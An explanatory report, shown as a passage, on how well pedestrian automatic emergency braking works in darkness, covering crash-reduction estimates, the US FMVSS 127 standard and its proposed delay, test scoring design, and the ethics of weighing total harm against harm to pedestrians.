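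Suppose the system prevents 32% of pedestrian crashes, and 32% of fatal ones, in all light conditions except on unlit roads in the dark. The next table gives the overall change for four possible effects on those roads in the dark: no effect, Cicchino's estimate, and the two ends of her interval. The 5% share of distance is an assumption for comparison.

| Weights | Share on unlit roads in the dark | 25% fewer there | No effect there | 32% more there | 133% more there |
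|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 5% | −32% | −30% | −29% | −24% |
| All pedestrian crashes | 14% | −31% | −28% | −23% | −9% |
| Fatal pedestrian crashes | 36% | −29% | −20% | −9% | +27% |

If the system has no effect on unlit roads, it prevents 28% of crashes but only 20% of deaths. The overall reduction stays between 24% and 32% when weighted by distance, whatever the system's effect on unlit roads. When weighted by deaths, the result ranges from a 29% reduction to a 27% increase, so the apparently small gap in the evidence, 71 crashes, leaves open whether the system reduces or increases deaths.

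The calculation may overstate how much the system helps, because fatal crashes also tend to happen at higher speeds, where Cicchino found less benefit. She had too few deaths to study them separately. For serious and fatal injuries together, her two methods give reductions of 21% and 3%, neither statistically significant. When crashes on unlit roads in the dark are excluded, the reductions are 33% and 30%.

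If the lower PARTS estimate is right and the whole benefit occurs in better light, the 8.5% reduction in crashes would mean a reduction of about 10% in crashes in those conditions, and of only about 6% in deaths.

### FMVSS 127: daylight and darkness

In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) for new cars and light trucks. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that vehicles must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness, so good results by day cannot make up for failure at night. NHTSA estimated that the whole standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

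The standard requires automatic braking to operate between 6.2 and 45.3 mph when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and up to 90 mph when the obstacle is a vehicle, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*. In the standard tests, which go up to 62 mph for a vehicle ahead, the car has to avoid the collision entirely rather than just slow down before impact.

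The pedestrian requirement has its own declared domain, with an upper limit of 45.3 mph. In 2019, 18% of US pedestrian deaths occurred in the dark on unlit roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more. The standard does not require a car traveling at the speed limit on those roads to brake for a pedestrian.

The standard's future is uncertain. Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider it, and in November 2024 the agency made small changes, including correcting an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). In January 2025 the industry's trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. The court paused the case in February while the new administration examined the rule.

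On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. Jacob (2026) points out in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* that the existing deadlines remain in force unless the agency completes the rulemaking. Some trade publications nevertheless reported the extension as already decided.

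One of the agency's reasons for the delay is that, in its preliminary tests of 2025 models, the systems did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light, the conditions in which pedestrians are most likely to die. The agency adds in its notice, quoted in Land Line's trade-press article *NHTSA*, that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore to sell, some vehicles. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

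The Alliance has argued in court that the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French, also records a warning from the Alliance's president, John Bozzella, that cars built to the current standard would drive unpredictably and frustrate their drivers. The warning concerns the trade-off between missing people in the dark and braking for shadows. The standard includes tests to limit these false alarms, so a manufacturer can't pass just by making the brakes more sensitive.

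### A pass mark for each condition or an average score

Suppose that car A avoids every collision in daylight tests and 40% of those in the dark, while car B avoids 84% in both. If three quarters of the score comes from daylight tests, A gets 85% and B gets 84%. If the score is instead weighted by pedestrian deaths, roughly three quarters of it comes from tests in the dark, so A gets 55% and B still gets 84%. With a pass mark of 80% in each condition, B passes and A fails regardless of the weights.

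An average score rewards every improvement. With a pass mark, a manufacturer gains nothing from raising a car's daylight result from 84% to 95%, though this might prevent many injuries. If the criterion is no contact, a car that slows from 40 mph to 10 mph before impact fails, as does one that never brakes, even though the pedestrian is far more likely to survive the slower impact.

Passing every test also becomes harder as the list of conditions grows. If a car has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only about a 60% chance of passing them all. Manufacturers then have to build in a larger margin, which takes time and may lead to more false alarms. But the tests offer no protection in conditions left off the list. A car could pass a darkness test with a dummy in ordinary clothes and still fail to detect a roadside worker.

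A regulator can combine the two by setting a minimum for each important condition and publishing a score for performance above it. The minimum for darkness could start low and rise over the years, so that poor performance at night would not delay the requirements for daylight. The proposed delay would do less harm than it might seem, since nearly all new cars already have some form of automatic braking, but in the meantime buyers have no guarantee of how well it works at night.

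### A smaller total or no group worse off

People who work on automated vehicles disagree about how far good results in one condition can make up for bad ones in another, which is also an ethical question. Supporters of a "positive risk balance" hold that a self-driving vehicle is acceptable if it causes less total harm than the human driving it replaces. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made such a balance a minimum requirement for licensing in 2017, and the dispute is over whether meeting it is enough.

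Suppose human drivers kill 800 vehicle occupants and 200 pedestrians a year in some country, and automated vehicles would kill 400 occupants and 260 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 34%, while pedestrian deaths would rise by 30%. Someone who accepts a positive risk balance would argue that refusing these vehicles means 340 more deaths a year, that these deaths matter as much as those of the additional pedestrians, and that waiting for a system that is better for everyone means accepting them in the meantime.

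Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and others reject this reasoning. They argue that a favourable total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. The 60 additional pedestrians would die to make people inside vehicles safer, without having agreed to this or benefited from it. In their view, a company should not be able to offset harm to pedestrians by protecting its customers, so the total must fall without leaving vulnerable groups worse off.

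Defenders of the total can reply that the result depends on how the groups are defined. If the groups are narrow enough, almost any change in traffic leaves one of them worse off, perhaps people in reflective clothing on unlit roads. Their opponents can answer that regulators should name vulnerable groups in advance, such as pedestrians, cyclists and children. There is also a statistical reason to name the groups, since no useful method can give a guarantee that holds for every conceivable group.

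Pedestrian braking at night is a much easier case than the imaginary country. If the system prevents a third of crashes in good light and none on unlit roads, nobody is worse off than without it, and it satisfies both principles. With 32% fewer deaths in other conditions, the share of pedestrian deaths that occur on unlit roads would rise from 36% to about 45%, although no more people would die there than before. So an increased share of this kind, like that of teenagers in the PARTS data, is not a sign of added harm.

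Actual harm would need a cause, such as drivers relying on the system by day and then paying less attention at night. Cicchino's estimate of 32% more crashes on unlit roads would include any such effect, but the estimate could easily be due to chance. Someone who counts only total harm could accept the system on the evidence for all crashes, while someone who requires that no group be worse off has to ask what would count as proof for people on unlit roads.

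That proof is hard to get. If the true effect is zero, even a very large study will nearly always have a confidence interval that includes some harm, so the requirement must tolerate a small possible increase. To rule out an increase of more than 10%, a study like Cicchino's would need about 2,500 pedestrian crashes on unlit roads in the dark, even if it estimated an effect of exactly zero. The PARTS analysis of August 2026 had 7,447 frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists in all conditions. If 14% of them happened on unlit roads in the dark, the analysis had only about 1,000 crashes in those conditions.
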